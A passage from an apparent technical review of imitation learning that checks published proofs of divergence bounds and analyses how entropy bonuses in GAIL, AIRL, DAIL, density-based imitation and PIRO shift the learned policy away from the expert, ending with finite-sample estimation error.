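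The printed proof has a normalisation error. Kim and colleagues use occupancies that sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the Jensen step needs an extra constant on the right-hand side, $\log(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is about −461 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With only one state, the unnormalised state entropy at this $\gamma$ is also about −461, below the printed lower bound of zero. The error does not change which policy is best.

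A harder problem is that the proof requires the next state and the action to have equal entropy given the current state, which need not hold when states are continuous. For example, if the next position is the current one plus 0.01 times the action, its entropy is lower than the action's by log 100 = 4.605. In the simulated Hopper, the action has three dimensions and the observed state has eleven. Given the current state, the possible next states form at most a three-dimensional surface, so their eleven-dimensional entropy is minus infinity. The mutual-information bonus may still encourage useful exploration there, but the theorem does not explain why.

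Kim and colleagues tested the bonus in a small world with ten rooms connected to a starting room, where an agent had 100 steps and no other reward. An agent that maximised only policy entropy visited 1.4 rooms on average, about the same as a random agent's 1.3. With the mutual-information term added at the weight given in the theorem, the agent visited 1.5 rooms, and with a hundredth of that weight it visited 6.7. Raising a lower bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds, and the best weight in this experiment came from tuning.

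### The Jensen–Shannon version of Theorem 2

Let $p$ be the learner's inverse dynamics for a transition and $q$ the expert's, and suppose that the learner's transitions already match. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, averaged over transitions, is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \log2 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac qp\Big)\Big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac pq\Big)\Big].$$

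Yang and colleagues next replace each $-\log(1+x)$ with $-\log x$ and obtain

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) \le \log2 + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

They credit this to Jensen's inequality, but $-\log(1+x) < -\log x$ for every positive $x$ because the logarithm is increasing. Jensen's inequality is for exchanging a function with an average, which this step does not do.

The resulting bound is true but uninformative, because its right-hand side is log 2 plus two nonnegative terms, and a Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2. The remaining steps of the proof only make the right-hand side larger. They replace the forward KL with the reverse KL, using an assumption discussed below, and then apply the KL version of Theorem 2. When the learner copies the expert perfectly, $x$ is 1 everywhere, and the faulty step replaces −log 2 with zero, so the bound keeps a log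 2 that should have cancelled.

Jensen's inequality does give a useful bound, by a different route. Since $-\log$ is convex, the equal mixture $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$ satisfies

$$-\log m \;\le\; -\tfrac12\log p - \tfrac12\log q.$$

Averaging under $p$ and adding $\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]$ to both sides gives $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) \le \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The same argument under $q$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) \le \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two left-hand sides, and so

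$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) \;\le\; \tfrac14\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big].$$

For the even split (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) against the expert, the reverse KL is 0.409 and the forward KL is 0.294, so the bound is 0.176. The true divergence is 0.081, and the published form gives 1.045.

### Sharper bounds and a repair

Crooks (2008), in *Inequalities between the Jensen-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences*, attributes the quarter bound to a 1991 paper by Lin. Taneja, Pardo and Menendez (1991), in *Some Inequalities Among Generalized Divergence Measures*, trace an inequality between the same two quantities to Burbea and Rao and to Sgarro. The sum of the two KL divergences is known as the Jeffreys divergence, but Crooks defines it as half that sum. His "one quarter of Jeffreys" is therefore one eighth of the sum, which is tighter than the bound just derived.

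Taneja, in *Refinement Inequalities Among Symmetric Divergence Measures*, proves the sharper result by comparing the functions that generate the divergences. With $x = p/q$, the sum of the KLs has the generator $(x-1)\log x$. Subtracting eight times the Jensen–Shannon generator leaves a function whose second derivative is

$$\frac{(x-1)^2}{x^2(x+1)} \ge 0.$$

The difference is therefore convex and is zero at 1, so it generates an f-divergence, which is non-negative by Jensen's inequality. Hence the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most one eighth of the sum. No smaller constant works for all pairs of distributions, because the ratio approaches one eighth as the two distributions approach each other.

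Crooks also gives a bound that never exceeds log 2, and its proof applies Jensen's inequality to the very expression in the proof of Yang and colleagues. The function $\log(1+e^z)$ is convex, and if $z = \log(q/p)$, its average under $p$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Therefore

$$-\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac qp\Big)\Big] \;\le\; -\log\big(1+e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}\big).$$

If the learner copies the expert perfectly, the right-hand side is −log 2, as it should be. Bounding the other half of the divergence in the same way and combining the two bounds gives $\mathrm{JS} \le \log\big(2/(1+e^{-J})\big)$, where $J$ is half the sum of the two KL divergences.

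All these bounds still contain the forward KL, whereas Theorem 2 controls only the reverse. The squared Hellinger distance, $h = 1 - \sum_x\sqrt{p(x)q(x)}$, avoids the difficulty. Taneja shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most $h$, and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -2\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\log\sqrt{q/p}\Big] \;\ge\; -2\log\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)q(x)} \;\ge\; 2h.$$

The last step uses $-\log y \ge 1-y$. (*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) states the weaker form $h \le \mathrm{KL}$, which would also do.) The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore at most half the reverse KL, with no condition on the forward KL. Applying this to state-action occupancies repairs the theorem:

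$$\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) \;\le\; \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) \;\le\; \tfrac12\big[C - H(s,a)\big].$$

This holds whether or not the transitions match. If they match, the left-hand side is also the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the inverse dynamics. Otherwise the two differ, because Jensen–Shannon lacks the exact chain rule that KL has. Yang and colleagues include a remainder term for this reason.

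The next table compares the bounds in three cases. In the second case, two actions have the same effect. The learner always takes the first action, and the expert takes the second action 1% of the time.

| Quantity | Even split (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the expert | Learner (1, 0), expert (0.99, 0.01) | Perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.081 | 0.0035 | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.084 | 0.0050 | 0 |
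| One eighth of the sum of KLs | 0.088 | infinite | 0 |
| Logarithmic bound of Crooks | 0.160 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One quarter of the sum of KLs | 0.176 | infinite | 0 |
| Half the reverse KL | 0.204 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| Published step | 1.045 | infinite | 0.693 |

The repaired proof still does not justify the entropy objective. With the constant $C = 2.526$ from the three-action example, the repaired bound is 0.735 for the even split and 0.883 for a perfect copy. Both values are above log 2, so the bound is uninformative. With the tighter constant of 2.342, obtained by comparing only policies that match the transitions, the bound for the even split falls to 0.644 and becomes slightly informative, but the bound for the copy is still 0.791. Under both constants, the copy still has a larger bound than the even split.

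### A small reverse KL does not imply a small forward KL

Yang and colleagues remove the forward KL by assuming that it is at most the reverse KL plus an error that vanishes as the reverse KL goes to zero. They call this assumption "somewhat trivial". They correctly argue that a small reverse KL makes the total variation distance small, but they are wrong that this in turn makes the forward KL small.

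The second case in the table is a counterexample. The reverse KL is −log 0.99 = 0.010, but the forward KL is infinite because the learner never takes an action that the expert sometimes takes. The problem remains when the learner's probability is small but not zero. If the learner took the second action with probability $10^{-10}$, the forward KL would be 0.174, about 17 times the reverse. As the expert's second action becomes rarer, the reverse KL goes to zero, but the forward KL stays infinite for a learner that never takes that action, so adding a vanishing error term would not make the assumption hold. Crooks makes the same point about the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can stay below a fixed value while the sum of the KLs grows without limit.

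A limit on the ratio between the two policies would make the assumption reasonable. Sason and Verdú derive bounds between divergences under such conditions in *f-Divergence Inequalities via Functional Domination*. For KL, comparing generators shows that if the learner gives every action at least a tenth of the expert's probability, the forward KL is at most 2.1 times the reverse. With at least half the expert's probability, the factor is 1.26. For discrete actions, a designer could guarantee such a limit by enforcing a minimum probability for every action, but a small reverse KL or a small entropy bonus does not guarantee one.

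### A checklist for reading such a proof

1. Write down the convex function, the quantity that varies and the weights of the average. If the two sides already compare at every single point, the step is not Jensen's inequality, and its equality conditions do not apply.
2. Check the direction against the objective. An objective that contains $-H$ needs a lower bound on $H$.
3. Set the learner equal to the expert. If the bound stays above zero, it cannot certify a perfect copy.
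4. Compare the bound with the largest value that the left-hand side can take.
5. Let the learner drop an action that the expert takes 1% of the time. Any forward KL in the bound, or in its assumptions, becomes infinite.
6. Check whether the occupancies sum to one, whether the Jeffreys divergence includes a factor of one half, and, for continuous variables, whether a change of units would change the answer.

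## Setting the entropy term so that the expert remains the optimum

The negative-entropy bound ranks learners wrongly because Yang and colleagues replaced the term that contains the expert's density with a constant. Restoring the term brings back the exact formula for the reverse KL between occupancy measures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\rho_E(s,a) - H(s,a).$$

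Kim and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is $\log\rho_E(s,a)$ and the bonus for occupancy entropy has a weight of 1. With the reward alone, the learner would do only what the expert does most often, while the bonus alone would spread its behavior over all states and actions. At weight 1, the optimum is the expert's own occupancy, where the divergence is zero. Using the wrong weight or the wrong entropy moves the optimum away from the expert.

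### The wrong weight

Suppose a designer adds a further entropy bonus with weight λ, so that the total weight is $1+\lambda$. With a single decision, the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,E) - \lambda H(\pi) = (1+\lambda)\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a) - \sum_a\pi(a)\log E(a).$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ leaves, up to a constant, the reverse KL between $\pi$ and a flattened version of the expert. The minimum is therefore

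$$\pi(a) \propto E(a)^{1/(1+\lambda)}.$$

The same formula holds when λ is negative. The total weight is then below 1, which sharpens the expert's preferences instead of flattening them. The results for the three-action example follow.

| Total weight on entropy | Best policy ($a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$) | Causal entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.329 |
| 0.5 | (0.92, 0.01, 0.07) | 0.317 | 0.127 |
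| 1 | (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) | 0.760 | 0 |
| 1.1 (λ = 0.1) | (0.69, 0.09, 0.22) | 0.808 | 0.002 |
| 2 (λ = 1) | (0.54, 0.18, 0.28) | 0.999 | 0.086 |
| Very large | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.389 |

Small errors in the entropy term cause little divergence between the learner and the expert, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of λ. At λ = 0.01 it is about 0.00003 nats. With one decision, raising the learner's probabilities to the power $1+\lambda$ and rescaling them recovers the expert. With several decisions, no such simple formula exists, since the flattened occupancy may not satisfy the balance equation.

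The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the reward scale to the entropy weight. Halving the reward scale has the same effect as doubling the entropy weight, so rescaling rewards to make training more stable can change which policy is best. Software that automatically adjusts the entropy weight until the policy reaches a target entropy can also change which policy is best, unless the target is the expert's entropy.

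### The wrong entropy

Most reinforcement learning software offers a bonus for causal entropy but not for state entropy. Using $\log\rho_E(s,a)$ as the reward with only the causal entropy bonus amounts to minimising the reverse KL *plus* the learner's state entropy, so the learner concentrates on the states the expert visits most.

Consider an agent that starts in a hall, chooses the left or the right room, and stays there for good. The expert goes left 80% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent spends half of its discounted time in the hall and half in a room. The log-density rewards the popular room during the whole stay, but the agent collects causal entropy only once, when it chooses. Working out the optimum gives

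$$\pi \propto E^{1/(1-\gamma)},$$

so at $\gamma = 0.5$ the learner squares the expert's probabilities and goes left 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises them to the hundredth power and practically always goes left. With state entropy restored, the exponent is 1 at any discount factor.

State entropy is hard to estimate, and the constructions below differ mainly in what they put in its place.

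### When entropy competes with matching

Many imitation methods learn a reward instead of estimating the expert's density. Whether an entropy bonus does any harm then depends on which rewards the method allows. Ho and Ermon made this precise with a duality theorem. Let $\psi(r)$ be a convex penalty on reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best policy, minus the penalty. Reinforcement learning on the resulting reward then gives the policy that solves

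$$\min_\pi\; \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi) - \lambda H(\pi), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \sup_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \psi(r)\Big].$$

Ho and Ermon use costs, which are negative rewards, and first state the theorem for λ = 1. The function $\psi^*$ measures the mismatch between the two occupancies, and its form depends on the penalty on rewards. To prove the theorem, they write both problems as one expression, which they minimise over policies and maximise over rewards. The expression is convex in the occupancy and concave in the reward, so the order of the two optimisations doesn't matter. The resulting policy is unique because causal entropy is strictly concave.

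The expert solves the combined problem exactly when some reward that makes the expert soft-optimal at entropy weight λ has the lowest possible penalty. The reward $\lambda\log E(a \mid s)$ always makes the expert soft-optimal, because it gives every state the value $\lambda\log\sum_a E(a \mid s) = 0$ in the soft Bellman recursion, which then returns $E$.

With no penalty, every reward is allowed, so the learner has to match every entry of the expert's occupancy and the entropy weight has no effect.

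With limited features, the allowed rewards are weighted sums of those features, with weights of any size. The mismatch is then infinite unless the learner's feature totals equal the expert's, so the solution is the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match. This is the fitted maximum causal entropy policy. The size of λ still doesn't affect the policy, because under a hard constraint the same policy maximises both the entropy and 0.01 times the entropy. It changes only the scale of the fitted reward.

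GAIL is a case of real competition. Its penalty allows any reward but prefers some to others, and the mismatch becomes a Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

When the learner's and expert's occupancies are equal, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The reward is then constant, so only the entropy bonus distinguishes one action from another, and the learner moves away from the expert.

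The divergence is minimized at the expert, so its slope there is zero, but the entropy's slope there is zero only if the expert is already as random as possible. Mixing 1% of the uniform policy into the expert of the example raises its entropy by 0.007 nats and increases the reverse KL by only 0.00005 nats. For a smaller λ, a smaller step in the same direction still improves the objective. So no positive λ leaves the expert as the optimum unless the expert is the policy with the highest entropy.

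The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also flatter near its minimum than reverse KL, so the same weight does more damage. At λ = 0.1, the best policy in the example is (0.62, 0.13, 0.25), with a reverse KL of 0.028, about twelve times the cost under the reverse KL objective. (Ho and Ermon leave out the factors of one half in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so this corresponds to λ = 0.2 on their scale.)

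Ho and Ermon say that their objective can imitate the expert exactly, which is true at λ = 0, the value they used on eight of their nine tasks. The exception was Reacher, a simulated arm, where raising λ from 0 to 0.001 gave a slight but statistically significant improvement with four demonstrations. A weight that small would add about a millionth of a nat of divergence in the three-action example, so the bias was probably negligible. The gain may have come from exploration or smoother training, and it is not evidence that a larger weight would be safe. A designer who wants more exploration early in training can start with a larger λ and reduce it to zero, which removes the bias at the end.

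### Rewards computed from the density ratio

GAIL is one of several methods that turn the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's into a reward. A well-trained discriminator estimates the logarithm of this ratio, $\ell = \log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual choices of reward and adds a new one, DAIL. The last two columns below follow from the paper's formulas.

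| Method | Reward | Reward when matched | Slope when matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\ell$ | 0 | 1 |
| GAIL | $\log(1+e^\ell)$ | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Forward KL (FAIRL) | $-\ell e^\ell$ | 0 | −1 |
| DAIL | $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,(\tanh\ell+1)$ | 0.25 | 0.375 |

These rewards are all constant when the occupancies match, so the argument about GAIL applies to each of them. The slope measures how strongly the reward penalizes a small departure from the expert. For a positive slope and a small λ, the shift in the log-probabilities is proportional to λ divided by the slope. An entropy weight of 0.1 therefore has about the same effect in GAIL as a weight of 0.2 with the plain reverse KL, and in DAIL about the same effect as 0.27. Switching reward functions while keeping the same entropy weight changes the bias.

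The negative slope of the forward KL reward is a worse problem. Suppose the learner plays (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), which uses $a_2$ slightly too often. The reward is −0.029 for $a_1$ and 0.179 for $a_2$, so a policy step that treats these rewards as fixed makes $a_2$ even more frequent. The fixed reward that does decrease forward KL is $e^\ell$. FAIRL did badly in both sets of tasks that Chirra and colleagues tried. They attribute this to its steep exponential penalties, but the reward's negative slope near the expert could also have contributed.

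DAIL was found by an automated search in which a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined and modified reward formulas. The search program trained a policy with each of 200 candidates and scored it by the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. On the simple video game used for the search, DAIL reduced that distance by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL. It also did better overall on other games and on simulated robots, although its median score on the robots was slightly below that of AIRL, which uses the first reward in the table.

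Chirra and colleagues seem too pessimistic in saying that their formula for the DAIL reward corresponds to no valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. A policy step treats the reward as fixed, so any reward $r$ that strictly increases with the density ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ gives the descent direction of some f-divergence. To construct that divergence, let $u = \rho_\pi/\rho_E$ and choose $h$ with $h(1) = 0$ and slope $h'(u) = -r(-\log u)$. The slope rises with $u$, so $h$ is convex. The DAIL reward increases with $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, so with a perfect discriminator and small steps, DAIL has the expert as its optimum, as GAIL does, provided neither gets an entropy bonus.

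DAIL's policies imitated the expert better than GAIL's and ended with lower entropy, close to that of a policy trained on the true reward. Chirra and colleagues attribute the difference in entropy to GAIL's reward, which stays clearly positive for nearly random behaviour, whereas DAIL's drops almost to zero.

### Penalties that hold the expert in place

The argument against positive entropy weights needs a divergence that is flat at its minimum. Distances with a kink at zero, like the absolute value, avoid it. Ho and Ermon discuss older methods in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the length of the weight vector is at most 1. The mismatch is then the ordinary distance between the two vectors of feature totals. With "reaches G" as the only feature, the objective is

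$$\min_\pi\; |P_\pi(G) - 0.8| - \lambda H(\pi).$$

To match the expert, the learner needs a reward of λ log 2 for reaching G, and the largest reward allowed is 1. The learner therefore reaches G 80% of the time as long as λ is at most 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44. At λ = 2 it reaches G 77% of the time. A bounded class of rewards acts as a hard constraint when λ is at or below a threshold and as a soft penalty when λ is above it.

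The same method works for whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference in their average reward, among rewards that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. When every pair of different actions is one unit apart, the three-action expert stays optimal if and only if $\lambda\log E(a)$ varies by at most 1 over the actions. Since log(0.72/0.08) = 2.197, the expert is exactly optimal for any λ up to 0.455. The Wasserstein objective is therefore unbiased at λ = 0.1, where the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon objectives are both biased.

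Zhu and colleagues recommend Wasserstein distances for a different reason. Early in training, a learner often visits states that the expert never visits. A Jensen–Shannon discriminator can then separate the two so easily that its output hardly changes with the policy, and a KL divergence may be undefined. The Wasserstein distance still reflects how far the learner is from the expert, if the measure of distance between states and actions is sensible.

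The threshold falls as the expert's least likely action becomes rarer, and it reaches zero if the expert never takes some available action. Even a small entropy bonus is therefore enough to move the optimum away from a nearly deterministic expert. If a neural network satisfies the limit on rewards only approximately, the optimum will also match the expert only approximately.

### Estimating the expert's density

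The most direct way to use the exact formula is to estimate $\rho_E$ from the demonstrations, freeze the estimate, and use its logarithm as the reward. This two-phase method is Neural Density Imitation, from *Imitation with Neural Density Models*.

1. Fit a density model to the expert's state-action pairs. Kim and colleagues tried an autoregressive model, which multiplies one conditional density per coordinate, and an energy-based model, which gives the density up to an unknown constant. The constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every reward.
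2. Train a policy by reinforcement learning on the log-density plus two bonuses, one for causal entropy and one for the mutual information between successive states. Together these stand in for occupancy entropy, through the lower bound on state entropy.

(The introduction of the paper prints the reward as the density itself, without the logarithm. In the three-action example that would make the best policy (0.47, 0.25, 0.28).)

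The reward stays fixed during the second phase, so the policy does not compete with a discriminator and training is less likely to become unstable. With one demonstration per task, the energy-based version scored 4,293 on Ant and 5,305 on a simulated humanoid, close to the experts' 4,362 and 5,417 and far above GAIL's 2,299 and 204. But any errors in the reward also remain. On Ant, the autoregressive model had false peaks, and the policy settled on them and scored 555. A discriminator could have corrected this because it would have kept training on learner behaviour that the expert never showed.

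In practice, the method does not use the weights that the theory prescribes. The software tuned the causal-entropy weight automatically, and Kim and colleagues chose the mutual-information weight by experiment. They report both return and closeness to the expert for three values of the mutual-information weight.

| Task | Expert's return | Weight 0.0001: return, KL | Weight 0.005: return, KL | Weight 0.1: return, KL |
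|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,567 | 3,506, 0.15 | 3,458, 0.11 | 1,057, 0.78 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,142 | 5,697, 0.32 | 4,511, 0.17 | 103, 1.41 |
| Walker | 5,006 | 5,171, 0.25 | 5,061, 0.22 | 2,710, 0.41 |
| Ant | 4,362 | 4,158, 0.51 | 4,293, 0.32 | −1,021, 2.41 |
| Humanoid | 5,417 | 5,752, 0.41 | 5,305, 0.12 | 142, 0.89 |

The KL here is the reverse KL between the learner's and expert's action distributions, averaged over the states the learner visits and divided by the value for a random policy, so it is not in nats. It does not measure differences between the states the two policies visit. It is one of the few direct measurements of imitation in this literature, which mostly reports return.

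On HalfCheetah, the learner could get a higher return while imitating the expert less closely. With the smallest entropy weight, it ran faster than the expert, and its return was 38% above the expert's 4,142. A perfect copy would have matched the expert's return, so the excess is a sign that the learner was behaving differently. Raising the weight to 0.005 roughly halved the KL divergence and brought the return down towards the expert's. At 0.1, the entropy bonus far outweighed the reward, and the learner no longer ran or behaved like the expert.

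The middle weight has the lowest KL on all five tasks, while the smallest weight has the highest return on four of them. Kim and colleagues explain that, with little state entropy in the objective, the learner concentrates on the expert's most common behaviour. The learner in the two-room example does the same when it goes left 94% of the time. But some of the differences are within the noise. On Humanoid, the KL of 0.41 has a spread of 1.82, and the two lower values on Walker are nearly equal.

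Under the theorem behind the method, the mutual-information weight should be near 1, ten times the value that ruined every policy in the table. The theorem's assumptions fail for continuous states, so a designer has to find the weight by trial. On four of the five tasks, a designer who judged by return alone would have chosen the weight that gave worse imitation.

### Penalising change instead of low entropy

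An alternative is to borrow the missing state density from the learner's previous policy. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, propose an upper bound on reverse KL that is easy to minimise and touches the true divergence at the previous policy. Let $\tilde\pi$ be that policy. Adding and subtracting its log-density gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\frac{\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)} + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\tilde\pi}).$$

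A discriminator trained on the previous policy estimates the logarithm in the first term, which then works as a fixed cost. The second term measures how far the new occupancy has moved from the old one. The bound on occupancy KL from the trajectory argument says that this is at most the discounted sum of the divergences between the two policies' actions. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) \le U(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\left[\log\frac{\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}\right].$$

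When $\pi = \tilde\pi$, the penalty for change vanishes and the upper bound $U$ equals the true divergence. Any new policy with a lower $U$ than the old one therefore has a lower true divergence too. The learner can lower the bound, retrain the discriminator and repeat, moving closer to the expert each round. The penalty contributes an entropy bonus, $-\log\pi$, to the objective, along with a $\log\tilde\pi$ term. Once the policy stops changing, the two terms cancel to first order, so the bonus causes no bias.

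This reasoning gave Arenz and Neumann a new account of AIRL. The discriminator in AIRL has a special form: its output is a learned function $g(s,a)$ minus $\log\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$. Training makes the output approach the log-ratio of the occupancies, so that

$$g(s,a) \approx \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s,a)} + \log\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s)} + \log E(a \mid s).$$

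The policy step then maximises $g$ plus causal entropy. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed AIRL in 2018 and justified it as a form of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that the discriminator's gradient estimates the gradient of the expert's likelihood. Arenz and Neumann object that the two gradients agree only once the learner already matches the expert, so this cannot be used to show that AIRL reaches that match. They also argue that AIRL isn't adversarial in the usual sense, because the $\log\pi$ inside its discriminator changes with the policy during the policy step, whereas an adversarial method holds the discriminator fixed. On their account, AIRL minimises a bound on reverse KL.

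With a single decision, the state ratio is 1 and $g$ is $\log E(a)$, so AIRL's best response is the expert itself, reached in one step. An adversarial learner that starts from the uniform policy faces the fixed reward $\log(E/\tilde\pi)$, which is highest for $a_1$. If it optimised that reward fully, it would always play $a_1$, and the next discriminator's reward would favour other actions. This is why adversarial methods need small policy steps. After convergence, AIRL's reward tends to $\log E(a \mid s)$, which could train a new policy from scratch, while the adversarial reward tends to a constant and could not. The entropy weight in AIRL has to be exactly 1 to recover the expert, because with a weight $w$ the one-step solution would be proportional to $E^{1/w}$.

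The published bound has an error in the multi-step case. Arenz and Neumann give the penalty for changing the policy a weight of 1 instead of the $1/(1-\gamma)$ derived above, because their expression for the trajectory KL contains an extra factor of $1-\gamma$. They therefore minimise the true divergence *minus* the KL between the new and old state distributions, which isn't an upper bound on the true divergence.

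In the two-room example, suppose the previous learner goes left with probability 16/17 and $\gamma = 0.5$. The published objective, which the learner maximises, is supposed to be a lower bound on minus the divergence, so it should never be positive. But it is highest for a learner that goes left half the time. Moving from 16/17 to one half raises the objective from −0.081 to 0.154, while the true divergence rises from 0.081 to 0.223. In the next round the best response to one half is 16/17 again, so the learner alternates between the two and never settles on the expert's 0.8. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its error in the log-odds would grow by a factor of 99 each round. With the corrected weight, the learner reaches the expert in one round.

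The error is harmless for small policy steps, because the missing term has zero slope at the previous policy. This may be why AIRL often works in practice. But Arenz and Neumann's main claim for their framework is that it converges even with large steps, which requires the heavier penalty. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is a hundred times heavier and would itself keep the steps small.

The method also has an offline version, which learns without acting in the environment. On HalfCheetah, it worked best with 10,000 policy updates per round, versus one for a comparable adversarial method. Both methods started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. The offline version failed to learn when it started from a random policy, so the experiment is weak evidence that large steps work when the learner is still far from the expert.

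### Guaranteed improvement through the reward

Limiting how much the reward changes in each round can also provide a guarantee. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) always uses the soft-optimal policy for the current reward and looks for rewards that make the expert's actions more likely. This lowers the forward KL, as fitting a maximum causal entropy policy does. With the entropy weight of 1, the expert remains the optimum if the class of rewards contains $\log E(a \mid s)$.

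Let $\mathcal{L}(r)$ be the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for reward $r$. Computing it for a new reward would require solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Chen and colleagues therefore use an approximation $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ that keeps the old policy, and prove that

$$\mathcal{L}(r_{\text{new}}) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(r_{\text{new}}) - C\varepsilon,$$

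where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. The right-hand side equals the true likelihood when the reward doesn't change. Choosing the reward that maximises it can therefore never lower the likelihood, provided that the policy step is exact.

The constant $C$ is so large that the best choice is always to leave the reward unchanged. Changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ by no more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. With three actions, the first term of $C$ is already 60,000. The likelihood never falls, as the theorem states, but only because the procedure never changes the reward.

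For rewards that are weighted sums of features, ordinary gradient steps give a stronger guarantee. The dual function is convex, and a bound on its curvature gives a safe step size. In the three-action example, where the feature is "reaches G", the curvature is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is at most 1/4, so any step size below 8 strictly lowers the forward KL until the features match. With neural-network rewards the problem is no longer convex, so a small step guarantees progress only while the gradient isn't zero.

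The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with a coefficient that it adjusts during training, and replaces exact policy optimisation with a few rounds of an ordinary reinforcement learning method. These changes lose the guarantee but let the policy move. Given one demonstration per locomotion task, PIRO achieved a return of 12,587 on HalfCheetah, compared with 12,266 for the expert and 1,299 for GAIL. On a harder task, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, PIRO had ten demonstrations and scored 254, compared with 1,063 for the expert and at most 44 for any other method. Chen and colleagues measured return, not likelihood, so the experiments do not show whether the likelihood rose in every round. PIRO's average return exceeded the expert's on four of the five locomotion tasks, which an exact copy of the expert would do only by chance.

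## Estimating the fit from a finite set of demonstrations

In practice, an engineer doesn't know the expert's expected feature totals $F(E)$, only their average $\hat F$ over $n$ demonstrations. Fitting to $\hat F$ gives weights $\hat\theta$ and a policy $\hat\pi$, which differs from the policy $\pi^*$ that the exact totals would give. In the three-action example with "reaches G" as the only feature, if 18 of 20 demonstrations reach G, the procedure matches 90% instead of 80% and returns (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) instead of (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). The forward KL rises from 0.294 to 0.339, slightly worse than the 0.338 of the uniform policy, which uses no data.

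### Approximation error and estimation error

The divergence splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

This follows from $\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = g(\theta) - H(E)$, where $g$ is the dual function. Because $g$ depends on the expert only through the expert's feature totals, and $\pi^*$ has the same totals, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = g(\theta) - H(\pi^*)$. Subtracting the second divergence from the first leaves $H(\pi^*) - H(E)$, which is the approximation error.

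The choice of features fixes the approximation error, here 0.294, and no amount of data lowers it. The estimation error is the divergence between an 80% and a 90% chance of reaching G:

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.044.$$

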